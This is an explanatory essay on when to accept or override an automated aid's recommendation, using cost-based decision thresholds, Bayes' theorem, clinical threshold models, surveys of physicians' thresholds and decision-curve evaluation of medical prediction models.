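# When to Accept or Override an Automated Recommendation: Thresholds Set by the Costs of Misses and False Alarms

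## How costs and probabilities decide when to override

An automated aid is a system that gives a person a verdict, score or recommendation on a case and leaves the decision to that person. Examples include software that marks mammograms as suspicious, an alarm that sounds in the cockpit during takeoff, a risk score that a judge reads before a bail hearing, and a chatbot that advises going to hospital. In each example, some condition is either present or absent, the aid indicates imperfectly which is true, and a person must decide whether to act. Overriding the aid means taking the action it did not recommend. A person overrides a negative by acting when the aid returned "no", and overrides a positive by holding back when it returned "yes".

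A person should act when the probability of the condition, given the automated aid's verdict and everything else known about the case, exceeds a threshold set by the costs of a miss and a false alarm. The same aid, with the same accuracy, may therefore deserve to be followed almost always when it returns "no" and questioned often when it returns "yes", or the reverse. Researchers usually ask whether people rely on such aids too much or too little, but expected-cost reasoning requires asking this separately for each verdict.

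The rule comes from statistical decision theory, the mathematics of choosing actions on uncertain evidence, and reached practical fields mostly through signal detection theory. In *The theory of signal detectability*, Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954) considered an observer who watches a fluctuating voltage for a set interval and must decide whether it is noise alone or noise plus a signal. Psychologists adopted the framework for experiments on hearing and vision, and later writers applied it to medicine, baggage screening and the courts.

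### From four outcomes to one threshold

Choosing whether to act on a condition that may be present or absent has four possible outcomes. Acting is a hit if the condition is present and a false alarm if it is absent. Not acting is a miss if the condition is present and a correct rejection if it is absent. Each outcome has a cost in money, pain or time. Even the right action can be costly. For example, *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* lists a cost of 15 for a detected and treated disease and 95 for an undetected one.

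Let p be the probability that the condition is present, and write K for the cost of each outcome. Then:

expected cost of acting = p × K(hit) + (1 − p) × K(false alarm)

expected cost of holding back = p × K(miss) + (1 − p) × K(correct rejection)

Collect the terms with p on one side and the terms with 1 − p on the other. Acting is cheaper when

p × [K(miss) − K(hit)] > (1 − p) × [K(false alarm) − K(correct rejection)]

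The first bracket is the extra cost of a miss over the right action in the same state; call it C_miss. The second is the extra cost of a false alarm, C_FA. Dividing through gives the rule in odds, where odds are the probability that something is so divided by the probability that it is not:

p / (1 − p) > C_FA / C_miss, which is the same as p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss)

The right-hand side of the last expression is the threshold probability. If the cost ratio R is C_miss/C_FA, the threshold is 1/(1 + R). Landy's handbook chapter, *Signal Detection Theory*, reaches the same result using gains, by comparing the odds with the "excess value" of being correct in each state.

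With equal costs, the threshold is 50%, and a person should act on whatever is more likely than not. If a miss is nine times as costly as a false alarm, the threshold drops to 10%. If a false alarm is four times as costly as a miss, it rises to 80%. With a low threshold, it can be correct to act on a problem that probably isn't there, even though this feels wrong to many people. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives an example from card payments. Suppose a bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent payment and loses $20 in goodwill by refusing a legitimate one. It earns 2% on legitimate payments it approves and loses the whole amount of fraudulent ones. On a $1,000 payment, C_miss is $1,020 and C_FA is $40, so the bank should refuse at any fraud probability above about 3.8%. On a $20 payment, the threshold is about 34%. The same score from an automated aid can therefore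 justify refusing the $1,000 payment but not the $20 one.

The rule assumes that both extra costs are positive. If a hit costs more than a miss, as when a treatment is worse than the disease, holding back is always best and an aid can't improve the decision. The threshold also depends on counting each cost only once. Elkan criticises a well-known table for loan decisions that charges the bank 5 for lending to a defaulter, 1 for refusing a good customer and nothing for either correct decision. Refusing a loan has the same effect on the bank's cash whoever the applicant is, so the 1 is a forgone profit, and totals from the table are wrong. The threshold is still right, because it depends only on the difference in cost between lending and refusing for each type of applicant. That difference is 5 for defaulters and 1 for good customers, so the bank should refuse when the chance of default is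 above one in six. If somebody counts the forgone profit twice, as a cost of refusing and again as a gain from approving, C_FA becomes 2 and the threshold rises from 17% to 29%.

### What a verdict does to the probability

The costs of misses and false alarms set the threshold, and the aid's recommendation changes the probability that the condition is present. How much it changes depends on the base rate and on the aid's sensitivity and specificity. The base rate is how common the condition is among the cases at hand. Sensitivity is the share of cases with the condition that the aid flags, and specificity is the share of cases without it that the aid clears.

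Take an aid for a condition with a base rate of 10%, a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. Over 1,000 cases, a person who always followed it would get these results:

| Aid's verdict | Condition present | Condition absent | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 90 hits | 45 false alarms | 135 |
| "No" | 10 misses | 855 correct rejections | 865 |
| All cases | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The aid is right in 945 cases, or 94.5%, but a "yes" is much less reliable than a "no". After a "yes", the condition is present in 90 of 135 cases, a posterior probability (the probability after taking the evidence into account) of 66.7%, so one "yes" in three is wrong. After a "no", the condition is present in 10 of 865 cases, or 1.2%.

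Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives these figures in a more portable form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before the evidence, here 100 to 900, or 1/9. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the condition is present than if it is absent. A "yes" occurs in 90% of present cases and 5% of absent ones, a ratio of 18, so the odds become 1/9 × 18 = 2, a probability of 66.7%. A "no" occurs in 10% of present cases and 95% of absent ones, a ratio of 2/19, so the odds become 1/9 × 2/19 = 1/85.5, a probability of 1.2%.

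The likelihood ratios stay the same wherever the aid is used, as long as its sensitivity and specificity hold up, but the prior odds depend on the setting. If this aid is moved to a population where only 1% of cases have the condition, a "yes" now means a 15.4% chance that the condition is present. Of a thousand cases, ten have the condition and the aid flags nine of them, along with about 50 cases that don't have it. Elkan proves the general version of this correction, assuming that cases with the condition look the same as before, as do cases without it, and only their proportions have changed.

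Some aids give a probability instead of a bare verdict. The probability can be used as it stands if it is calibrated, meaning that among the cases given probability p, the true share of positives is p (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024, *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*). A person with a calibrated score and no other information just compares it with the threshold.

A program that gives only a verdict has already compared a score with a cutoff. Standard learning algorithms aim for the highest accuracy, as Elkan points out, so in effect they use a cutoff of 50%. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, criticize programs that output only a category based on an "often unexplained decision threshold". A "no" from such a program may come from a score of 30%. A person with a cost ratio of 9 has a threshold of 10%, so they would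 override that "no" while still accepting the program's estimate. They reject only the costs that its designers built into the cutoff.

### When the aid can change the decision at all

If the person knows only the aid's verdict about the case, acting after a "yes" is right when the odds of 2 exceed 1/R, which means the cost ratio R is above 0.5. Acting after a "no" is right when the odds of 1/85.5 exceed 1/R, which means R is above 85.5. Between 0.5 and 85.5, the person should follow the aid's recommendation. Below 0.5, a false alarm is so much worse than a miss that the person shouldn't act even after a "yes". Above 85.5, a miss is so much worse than a false alarm that the person should act even after a "no".

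The same limits follow from the total cost of three fixed policies over the 1,000 cases. Costs are measured in units of one false alarm, and correct actions have zero cost.

| Cost ratio | Never act | Always act | Follow the aid | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 25 | 900 | 47.5 | Never act |
| 1 | 100 | 900 | 55 | Follow the aid |
| 9 | 900 | 900 | 135 | Follow the aid |
| 50 | 5,000 | 900 | 545 | Follow the aid |
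| 100 | 10,000 | 900 | 1,045 | Always act |

The aid is most useful at a cost ratio of 9, where a person without it would be indifferent between acting on everybody and acting on nobody. Its value shrinks as the ratio moves away from 9 and reaches zero at 0.5 and 85.5. Users whose ratio falls outside that range therefore lose nothing by ignoring the aid, even though it is right 94.5% of the time.

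The range changes with the base rate. In the population where 1% of cases have the condition, it runs from 5.5 to 940.5. There, a person for whom a miss and a false alarm are equally costly should ignore every "yes" from the aid, even though its sensitivity and specificity are unchanged and its accuracy is slightly higher, at just under 95%.

### What it takes to override

People rarely know only the verdict. A doctor has examined the patient, and a judge has the defendant standing in court. Call what the person knows and the aid did not use the person's own evidence, and assume for now that it is independent of the aid's errors: whether the condition is present or absent, the evidence turns up just as often in the cases the aid gets wrong as in those it gets right. Then its likelihood ratio, L, multiplies in like any other:

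posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of the verdict × L

Overriding a "no" is right when L/85.5 > 1/R, or equivalently when L > 85.5/R. Overriding a "yes" is right when 2L < 1/R, or equivalently when L < 1/(2R).

At equal costs, overturning a "no" takes evidence 85.5 times as probable under presence as under absence, while overturning a "yes" takes evidence only twice as probable under absence as under presence. At a cost ratio of 9, a "no" takes evidence 9.5 times as probable under presence, and a "yes" takes evidence 18 times as probable under absence. The "no" is now easier to overturn, even though the aid and the patients are the same. The two verdicts are equally hard to overturn at a cost ratio of about 6.5, where each takes evidence about 13 times as probable under the opposite state.

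Changing the costs or base rates moves both requirements up or down together, but one is always 171 times the other. This is because a "yes" from this aid multiplies the odds by a factor 171 times as large as a "no" does. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, state the general result that how far a person's standard of evidence should shift between an alert and no alert depends only on how diagnostic the aid is.

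A concrete piece of evidence makes the reversal easier to see. Say a doctor can look for a physical sign that 60% of patients with the condition have and 5% of those without it. Finding the sign has a likelihood ratio of 12, and not finding it has one of 40/95, or about 0.42. At equal costs, finding the sign falls far short of overturning a "no" (12 against 85.5), but not finding it is enough to overturn a "yes" (0.42 against 0.5). So the doctor should treat only when the aid and the sign agree. At a cost ratio of 9 the sign does overturn a "no" (12 against 9.5), while its absence comes nowhere near overturning a "yes" (0.42 against 1/18). The doctor should treat when either one points to the condition. Rounded to whole cases, the four simple policies come out like this over the 1,000 patients:

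| Policy | Misses | False alarms | Accuracy | Cost at ratio 1 | Cost at ratio 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the aid | 10 | 45 | 94.5% | 55 | 135 |
| Follow the sign | 40 | 45 | 91.5% | 85 | 405 |
| Act only if both are positive | 46 | 2 | 95.2% | 48 | 416 |
| Act if either is positive | 4 | 88 | 90.8% | 92 | 124 |

At a cost ratio of 9 the cheapest policy is also the least accurate one in the table.

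Everything in the last few paragraphs assumes independence, which is a strong assumption. Swets and colleagues warn that including the same information twice "would artificially double its impact". If the aid has already taken the sign into account, or something that goes with it, the patients it wrongly clears will be mostly those without the sign. If only one of the ten missed patients has the sign, instead of six, its likelihood ratio among the patients the aid clears is 2. The posterior after a "no" plus the sign is then 2.3%, and a doctor with a threshold of 10% should accept the "no". Similarly, a second opinion that agrees with the aid adds less than it seems to if it was formed from the same image.

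The best reason to override an aid is a fact it had no way of using. The standard example, which Swets and colleagues take from the psychologist Paul Meehl, is a statistical formula that gives Professor X an 84% chance of going to the cinema tomorrow. A clinician who knows that the professor has just broken a leg and is immobilised in a cast can override the formula without weighing misses against false alarms. The closest real case Swets and colleagues offer is a psychiatric patient who threatens a named victim, which happens too rarely to be a variable in the two formulas for predicting violence that they discuss. Specialists disagree about how apt the analogy is. The developers of one of those formulas first thought that clinicians' adjustments might help and later concluded that they hurt. I suspect part of the trouble is that people can mistake nearly any hunch for a fact as decisive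 as the broken leg.

### Why "trust it if it beats you" is not enough

Being right more often is a poor reason to defer to either the person or the automated system. Metz (1979), in *Applications of ROC Analysis in Diagnostic Image Evaluation*, observes that a physician who always declares a disease absent will be right 95% of the time if 5% of patients have it. His second example is stronger because it holds the population fixed. Two tests examine the same 1,200 cases, 200 of them positive. Test A misses 60 and raises 100 false alarms, while test B misses 120 and raises 40. Both are right in 1,040 cases, about 87%. Yet test A is better whenever a miss costs more than a false alarm, and test B is better whenever a miss costs less. Percent correct hides this difference because it treats the two errors as equally costly.

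Accuracy also mixes how well a detector tells the two states apart with how readily it answers "yes", which signal detection theory was designed to separate. Wixted (2026) illustrates this in the encyclopedia article *Signal Detection Theory* with two people taking a memory test in which half the faces are old and half are new. The first person gets 84% of each kind right. The second recognises 98% of the old faces but also calls half of the new ones old, for an average of 74%. Their memories are about equally good by the theory's measure, but the second person needs less evidence to answer "old". If missing an old face cost more than about two and a half times as much as a false alarm, the second person would be the better one to rely on.

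Even when measured by expected cost instead of accuracy, a track record describes all cases together, while the decision concerns one. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines a baseline and a benchmark to capture this difference. The baseline is the best a rational person could do without looking at individual cases, by always going with the better of human and AI. The benchmark is what the same person achieves by choosing case by case. The paper also distinguishes following the aid at the wrong rate from following it on the wrong cases. In the example, a doctor with a cost ratio of 9 overrides the "no" verdicts in which the sign is present, about 49 of 865, and lowers the cost from 135 to 124. A doctor who overrides 49 of them at random relies on the aid just as often but raises the cost to about 178.

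Always following the aid is optimal when the person's own evidence is too weak to change the decision. In the example, this is true for cost ratios between about 1.2 and 7.1. Above that range, finding the sign overturns a "no", and below it, not finding the sign overturns a "yes". A better aid widens the range, so deference is right more often. Combining the person's evidence with the aid's often adds little anyway. Meyer and Kuchar measure detectors by how many standard deviations separate their readings with and without a signal. A person at 1.0 with independent information and an aid at 1.0 can together reach about 1.3. With an aid at 2.0, the same person raises the combined result only to 2.06, and a person who gives the aid too little weight lowers it below what the aid would achieve alone.

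The other situation that favours a fixed rule is not knowing how the two parties' errors overlap. Peng and colleagues consider a person and an algorithm, both perfectly calibrated, and any fixed method for turning their two probabilities into one yes-or-no classification, such as averaging them or siding with whoever is more confident. A method is reliable if it never does worse than the less accurate of the two. They prove that the only reliable methods always defer to the same party, except where the other is completely certain. This is because a forecaster can be calibrated across all cases but badly miscalibrated within a subset. Suppose a doctor rates 100 cases at 90%, and 90 are positive. Both parties can be calibrated even if the ten negative cases are exactly those the algorithm rates at 40%. Averaging the two figures gives 65%, so acting on the average would be wrong in all ten.

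This theorem is narrow because it counts all errors equally and requires a guarantee against every conceivable pattern of overlap. Anybody who knows something about the overlap can do better. Peng and colleagues name the two usual sources of such knowledge, which are independence of the errors and data on both parties' predictions and the true outcomes. The doctor with the physical sign was relying on independence. It would be safer to have data on how often the sign was present in patients whom the aid had cleared but who turned out to be ill. Collecting that data means following up the patients the aid cleared, and a clinic that trusts its aid has the least reason to call them back.

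## Treating or testing a patient who may be ill

In 1975 two American physicians, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, introduced the threshold rule to medicine in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They considered a doctor who has to decide whether to treat a patient who may be ill, and who has no further test to order. Let B be the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease, and H the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. The doctor should treat when the probability of disease is above

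1 / (1 + B/H)

This is the threshold probability derived earlier, with B/H as the cost ratio.

B must be the net benefit because ill patients usually suffer the harm of a treatment as well as getting its benefit. *Dichotomous tests* (2018), a textbook chapter from the University of California, San Francisco, shows this with an antiviral drug that shortens flu by about a day. If the extra day of health is worth $160 and the drug costs $60, B is $100 and H is $60, so the doctor should treat when the chance of flu is above 37.5%. Without subtracting the drug's price from the benefit, the threshold would wrongly be 27%. According to *A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes*, a 1999 commentary by Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi, the model also assumes that the patient either has one particular illness or doesn't, that an effective treatment exists, and that the treatment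 does the same harm to ill and well patients.

*Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* works out a threshold for operating on ovarian tumours. The ADNEX model estimates the risk that a tumour is malignant from ultrasound findings, a blood marker, the patient's age and a few other facts. The paper measures harm by the percentage of patients who die or suffer severe illness. It puts this figure at 15% for women with cancer who have surgery, 95% for women whose cancer is missed, 5% for women with a benign tumour who have surgery, and 0% for those with a benign tumour who don't. The benefit of treating a cancer, B, is therefore 95 − 15 = 80, and the harm of an unneeded operation, H, is 5, so the threshold is 5/85, or 5.9%. A surgeon who accepts these figures should be willing to do up to 16 unneeded operations to treat one cancer.

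Of the patients in the example, 41% had cancer, and a cutoff of 31% classifies the most patients correctly. The table shows results for 1,000 such patients, calculated from the published sensitivities and specificities and the costs. The last column counts deaths and severe illness beyond what would have happened if every decision had been right.

| Cutoff for operating | Correct decisions | Missed cancers | Unneeded operations | Extra deaths or severe illness |
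|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operate on everybody | 41% | 0 | 590 | 30 |
| 6% | 76% | 8 | 230 | 18 |
| 20% | 85% | 29 | 118 | 29 |
| 31% | 86% | 49 | 89 | 44 |
| 50% | 84% | 98 | 59 | 82 |

The most accurate cutoff, 31%, does more harm than operating on everybody. About 9% of the women it labels low-risk have cancer, which is above the surgeon's threshold of 5.9%, so a surgeon who sees only the label should override every "low risk" and accept every "high risk". With the 6% cutoff, only about 2% of the low-risk group have cancer, and the surgeon should accept both labels. Seeing the estimated risk is better still, because the surgeon can then override the 31% cutoff only for women whose risk is between 6% and 31%.

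### When a test is worth doing

Often a doctor can order a test before deciding whether to treat. For these cases, Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) replaces the single threshold with two. Below the "testing" threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the "test-treatment" threshold, the doctor should treat without testing. Between the two, the doctor should test and use the result to decide whether to treat.

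Both thresholds come from comparing the expected costs of three strategies. Let p be the probability of disease before the test, and let T be the harm of the test itself, including its risk, discomfort and price, in the same units as B and H. Measuring each cost against the best action for that patient gives:

cost of doing nothing = p × B

cost of treating without a test = (1 − p) × H

cost of testing and following the result = p × (1 − sensitivity) × B + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity) × H + T

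In the last line, ill patients lose B when the test misses their disease, well patients suffer H when it gives a false alarm, and everybody bears T. Testing is better than doing nothing when the last line is smaller than the first, which simplifies to

p × sensitivity × B > (1 − p) × (1 − specificity) × H + T

The left side is the gain to the ill patients whom the test finds. The right side is the harm to the well patients whom it flags, plus the harm of testing. Solving for p gives

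testing threshold = [(1 − specificity) × H + T] / [sensitivity × B + (1 − specificity) × H]

Testing is better than treating everybody when the well patients whom it spares gain more than the ill patients whom it misses lose, again allowing for T:

(1 − p) × specificity × H > p × (1 − sensitivity) × B + T

test-treatment threshold = [specificity × H − T] / [specificity × H + (1 − sensitivity) × B]

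With the ovarian costs and a harmless test that has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, the testing threshold is 0.5/72.5, or 0.7%, and the test-treatment threshold is 4.5/12.5, or 36%. If the doctor thinks a patient has a 40% chance of cancer, a negative result divides the odds by nine, which leaves a probability of 6.9%. That is still above the 5.9% threshold for surgery, so the patient should have surgery anyway. If a patient has a 0.5% chance of cancer, a positive result raises it only to 4.3%, so she should not have surgery.

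Pauker and Kassirer would advise both doctors to skip the test. But an automated aid often runs on every scan or record, whether or not the doctor requests it. The doctor can then use the two thresholds to decide when to override it. If the patient's probability of disease before the aid's result is above the test-treatment threshold, the doctor should override every negative, and if it is below the testing threshold, every positive. Which kind of override is more common depends on the patients. In a group like the ADNEX patients, where 41% have cancer, many women have a risk above 36% and few have a risk below 0.7%, so nearly all the justified overrides would be of negatives.

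The National Academies' primer on the threshold model, *The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, considers men with chest pain typical of angina, about 90% of whom have coronary artery disease. An exercise test finds about 70% of people with the disease and wrongly flags about 15% of those without it. An abnormal result raises the probability of disease to 98%, and a normal result lowers it to 76%. Most physicians would start medical treatment at a probability much lower than 76%, so a normal result shouldn't change their decision.

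Doctors can also override negative results too readily if they confuse the share of ill patients whom a test misses with the share of negative results that are wrong. UCSF says its teachers often hear that, because urinalysis misses 20% of urinary infections, every baby with a fever and a negative urinalysis also needs a urine culture. For a baby boy with a 40% chance of infection, a negative urinalysis lowers the chance to 13.5%, which may justify the culture. For one with a 2% chance, it lowers the chance to 0.4%, and doctors would have to culture more than 200 such babies to find one infection.

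The harm of the test narrows the range in which testing pays. If the 90% test for ovarian cancer itself killed or severely harmed one patient in a hundred, T would be 1, and the range would shrink from 0.7–36% to 2.1–28%. If T were above about 3.8, no patient should have the test at all. UCSF gives comparable figures for a rapid flu test that finds 75% of cases and clears 95% of people without flu:

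| Flu test | Don't test or treat below | Treat without testing above |
|---|---|---|
| Imperfect and free | 4% | 70% |
| Perfect, costs $10 | 10% | 83% |
| Imperfect, costs $10 | 17% | 57% |

The table also shows why the decision to test differs from the decision to follow a result. A doctor who puts the chance of flu at 10% shouldn't spend $10 on the test. But if the patient has already paid for a test and taken it at home, a positive result raises the probability to 62.5%, and the doctor should treat. At 60% the test is again not worth buying, but if the patient already has a negative result, the probability falls to 28%, and the doctor should withhold the drug. Once a result exists, the doctor should use the limits for a free test. This applies to any aid that has already run, so users shouldn't ignore its output just because they wouldn't have ordered it.

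### What thresholds doctors hold

Estimates of the thresholds doctors use depend heavily on the question researchers ask. Ebell, Locatelli and Senn (2015), in *A novel approach to the determination of clinical decision thresholds*, gave 200 American and Swiss clinicians short written cases online. The researchers randomly varied the probability of disease and asked each clinician whether to rule the disease out, order tests or rule it in. They then estimated a test threshold, the probability at which clinicians switch from ruling the disease out to testing, and a treatment threshold, the probability at which they switch from testing to ruling it in.

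| Condition and threshold | US | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|
| Flu, test | 4.5% | 32% |
| Flu, treatment | 55% | 68% |
| Acute coronary syndrome, test | 3.8% | 0.7% |
| Acute coronary syndrome, treatment | 76% | 58% |
| Pneumonia, treatment | 48% | 64% |

Acute coronary syndrome covers heart attacks and the unstable angina that can precede them. Only two of the differences are statistically significant, those in the test threshold for flu and the treatment threshold for acute coronary syndrome. The results for the leg clot and urinary infection cases were hard to interpret, perhaps because the cases were poorly worded. The range in which clinicians wanted tests was wider for acute coronary syndrome than for flu, which makes sense because a mistake in either direction matters more with the heart condition.

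The high treatment thresholds are easier to understand as test-treatment thresholds, because the clinicians could always order another test. If no test were available, a threshold of 76% would mean that treating somebody who doesn't have acute coronary syndrome is about three times as bad as failing to treat somebody who does, which seems strange. If a harmless test with 95% sensitivity and specificity is available, a test-treatment threshold of 76% corresponds to a treatment threshold of only about 14%.

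Doctors do report low thresholds when they have no test left to order. The National Academies primer discusses suspected pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lung, in patients allergic to the dye used in the definitive scan. Many physicians say they would give these patients blood thinners if the chance of a clot were as low as 5 to 10%. This implies that they consider missing a clot 9 to 19 times as bad as treating a patient without one. Anyone designing an aid to recommend treatment should therefore be careful about taking its cutoff from a survey in which doctors could always ask for more tests.

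A test result should not change a doctor's threshold, and one survey found roughly that. *The impact of a rapid home test on telehealth decision-making for influenza* reports a survey of clinicians who were asked about flu cases before and after seeing a home test result. Their test threshold went from 23.7% to 26.3%, and their treatment threshold went from 62.8% to 59.4%. Both test thresholds are far above the 4.5% for American clinicians in the earlier study, which was also about flu.

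Doctors may find it easier to state a trade-off than a probability. *What Constitutes High Risk for Venous Thromboembolism?* reports a survey on preventing clots in hospital patients. The survey asked doctors what probability of a clot counts as high risk, and how many patients they would treat to prevent one clot. The preventive drug stops about 37% of clots, so a doctor who would treat at most 100 patients to prevent one clot has a threshold of 1/(100 × 0.37), or 2.7%. The article describes multiplying by 37% instead of dividing by it, which would give 0.37%. That looks like a mistake, and it makes the threshold more than seven times too low.

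### Objections and how far they reach

Doctors' decisions move in the direction that the threshold model predicts. Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014), in *How do physicians decide to treat*, gave 41 participants, nearly all practising physicians, cases that varied in the ratio of benefit to harm. Three cases described a patient with a 50% chance of pulmonary embolism. In the middle case, 40 of the 41 would treat. Only 16 would treat when the harm was greater relative to the benefit, and all 41 would when it was smaller. In three cases about acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, 27 would treat in the middle case, 8 when the relative harm was greater and 36 when it was smaller.

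The size of the change is harder to reconcile with the model. The published figures for benefit and harm favoured treatment in all six cases, and the survey gave the physicians the calculated threshold before the first case for each disease. Even so, 25 of 41 declined to treat the lung clot in the high-harm case, and 33 of 41 declined to treat the leukaemia. Because most physicians knew the basics of decision analysis, Djulbegovic and colleagues conclude that they were rejecting the rule and not just making arithmetic errors.

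One explanation is regret. The physicians also marked on sliding scales how much they would regret failing to treat an ill patient and how much they would regret treating a well one. Putting the ratio of the first answer to the second into the 1975 formula gives each physician a regret threshold. For the high-harm lung clot, the ratios ran from 0.05 to 18.8, so the thresholds ran from 95% down to 5%. The median ratio was 0.98, which puts the median threshold almost exactly at the 50% chance in the case. The regret thresholds matched 31 of the 41 decisions, while the threshold from published figures matched 16. A third model, which combines the two kinds of threshold, did best across all six cases combined, but it did worse than the threshold from published figures when the harm of treating a lung clot was low. This is weak evidence about how doctors think, because there were only 41 participants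 and the combined model uses their own answers.

Regret is a reason to question the use of published figures for B and H, but not the formula, which also produced the regret thresholds. If a doctor's regret reflects a harm that the figures leave out, such as a patient's fear of bleeding, that harm belongs in H. If it reflects only the doctor's own fear of blame, it is hard to see why it should affect the patient's treatment. The figures may also overstate the benefit by ignoring the chance that the treatment won't work. *Threshold analysis in the presence of both the diagnostic and the therapeutic risk* (Felder and Mayrhofer, 2017) adds that chance to the model, which raises the threshold. In the ovarian example, halving the benefit of surgery would raise the threshold from 5.9% to 11.1%.

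A different objection is that the formula can count the same outcome twice. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) use the example of rivaroxaban, a blood thinner for people who have already had one clot, in *The threshold model revisited*. In a trial lasting 6 to 12 months, 42 of 594 patients on placebo had another clot (7.1%), against 8 of 602 on the drug (1.3%), a relative reduction of about 81%. The drug also raised the rate of what they count as major bleeding by 4.8 percentage points. If a bleed and a clot are equally bad, the original model gives a threshold of 0.048/(0.812 × 0.071), or 83%, but doctors don't wait until they are that sure of a clot before prescribing a blood thinner.

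If p is the patient's chance of another clot, the 7.1% risk of a clot should not also be counted in the drug's benefit. For a patient who would otherwise have a clot, the benefit is an 81% chance of avoiding it. Djulbegovic and colleagues avoid this double counting by treating the tendency to form clots as certain and asking how high the risk of a new clot must be to justify the drug. The threshold is 0.048/0.812, or 5.9%, which matches the ovarian threshold only by coincidence. The average patient in the trial had a 7.1% risk and so, by this threshold, should take the drug. This matters for automated aids because many of them predict future events rather than diagnose present diseases. A doctor who compared such an aid's 7.1% with a threshold of 83% would wrongly override it every time it recommended treatment.

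Thresholds also vary between patients with the same disease. Most patients think a bleed is about three quarters as bad as a clot, and using that weight lowers the rivaroxaban threshold to 4.4%. Some patients would accept 22 bleeds to avoid one clot, which lowers it to 0.3%. A patient with a 3% risk should take the drug if a clot seems at least twice as bad as a bleed, and refuse it if the two seem equally bad. Guidelines use 3%, 15% and 30% to mark low, intermediate and high risk of another clot, but Djulbegovic and colleagues point out that they rarely explain how patients' values were taken into account. Their comparison with the guidelines is loose, because the guidelines measure risk over five years and the trial lasted a year at most.

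Perhaps the most common complaint about the model is that nobody can give exact numbers for B and H. Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From Pre-test and Post-test Probabilities to Medical Decision Making*, think this is why so few doctors use it. They suggest that the doctor start with the probability of illness, p, and ask whether failing to treat an ill patient is at least (1 − p)/p times as bad as treating a well one. At 20%, the question is whether it is at least four times as bad.

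One example is a healthy woman who has bacteria in her urine but no symptoms. She has about a 6% chance of developing symptoms, so antibiotics are justified only if undertreatment is at least about 16 times as bad as overtreatment. The doctor and patient can make this comparison separately for illness, antibiotic resistance and money. If all three comparisons favor the same choice, the doctor and patient don't need to combine them. If the comparisons conflict, the calculation can't determine which matters most, so the doctor and patient still have to decide.

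The same question helps in deciding whether to override an aid. A woman labeled low-risk by the 31% version of ADNEX still has about a 9% chance of cancer. The surgeon only has to decide whether missing a cancer is more than ten times as bad as an unneeded operation, and doesn't need to know whether it is 16 or 40 times as bad.

Official thresholds can be as debatable as private ones. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* describes how American heart associations lowered the threshold for preventive heart treatment in 2013 and a later government task force raised it again. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* warns that guideline writers like thresholds that are easy to remember, and that a round number some way from the best cutoff puts patients who fall between the two at extra risk.

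### Judging a prediction model across thresholds

Since doctors and patients have different thresholds, a prediction model needs judging at more than one of them. Net benefit does this by counting the ill patients whom doctors would treat if they followed the model, minus a penalty for the well patients whom they would also treat. *Validation of the Toronto recurrence inference using machine-learning for post-transplant hepatocellular carcinoma model*, which tests a model for predicting the return of liver cancer after a transplant, gives the usual formula for n patients:

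net benefit = true positives/n − (false positives/n) × threshold/(1 − threshold)

The weight on false positives is the threshold odds, H/B. At a threshold of 50%, one false positive cancels out one true positive, while at 5.9%, 16 false positives cancel out one true positive. The idea is much older than its use in medicine. *Implementation of a net benefit parameter in ROC curve decision thresholds*, a study of AI for mammography, traces the formula to an article Peirce published in 1884.

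A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold, for the model and for the two policies that need no model: treating everybody and treating nobody. Treating nobody always has a net benefit of zero. The published sensitivities and specificities for ADNEX give these points on its curve:

| Threshold | False positives that cancel one true positive | ADNEX | Operate on everybody |
|---|---|---|---|
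| 5.9% | 16 | 0.387 | 0.373 |
| 10% | 9 | 0.378 | 0.344 |
| 20% | 4 | 0.352 | 0.263 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.253 | −0.180 |

At a threshold of 5.9%, the model is only slightly better than operating on everybody. The difference of 0.014 is equivalent to treating about 14 more cancers per 1,000 patients. It can also be presented as a net reduction in unnecessary interventions, a measure that *Explainable, modality-adaptive radiomics for MGMT methylation prediction in high-grade glioma* uses for an AI model that predicts a genetic feature of brain tumours. For ADNEX, the net reduction is about 23 unneeded operations per 100 patients, after accounting for the cancers the model misses. The model's advantage grows at higher thresholds because operating on everybody becomes a worse policy.

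Researchers can draw the curve over a range of thresholds instead of settling on one. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* suggests setting the range by asking doctors for the largest and smallest numbers of unneeded interventions they would accept to find one case. For ovarian surgery, a very cautious person might choose a threshold as low as 1%, and in severe illness the upper limit rarely exceeds 50%. If the model has the highest net benefit across the whole range, doctors who weigh misses and false alarms differently can still agree to use it.

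Net benefit measures what would happen if doctors followed the model at their threshold in every case, so it doesn't show whether doctors would do better or worse by sometimes overriding the model based on what they know about the patient. Researchers have to study doctors' decisions to find that out.

### How recent studies use thresholds to evaluate medical AI

Studies of medical AI published since 2025 have adopted these methods unevenly. *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for AI in heart imaging, recommends that developers interpret errors by their clinical consequences and lists decision curve analysis as an established way to do so. According to the checklist, a screening tool may need high sensitivity, while a tool that controls access to further care may need high specificity. However, the review *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice* found that decision curves are still uncommon in heart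 surgery. One large comparison that used them reported a modest advantage for machine learning over the established risk score. For most published models, the review found no evidence that using them would improve decisions.

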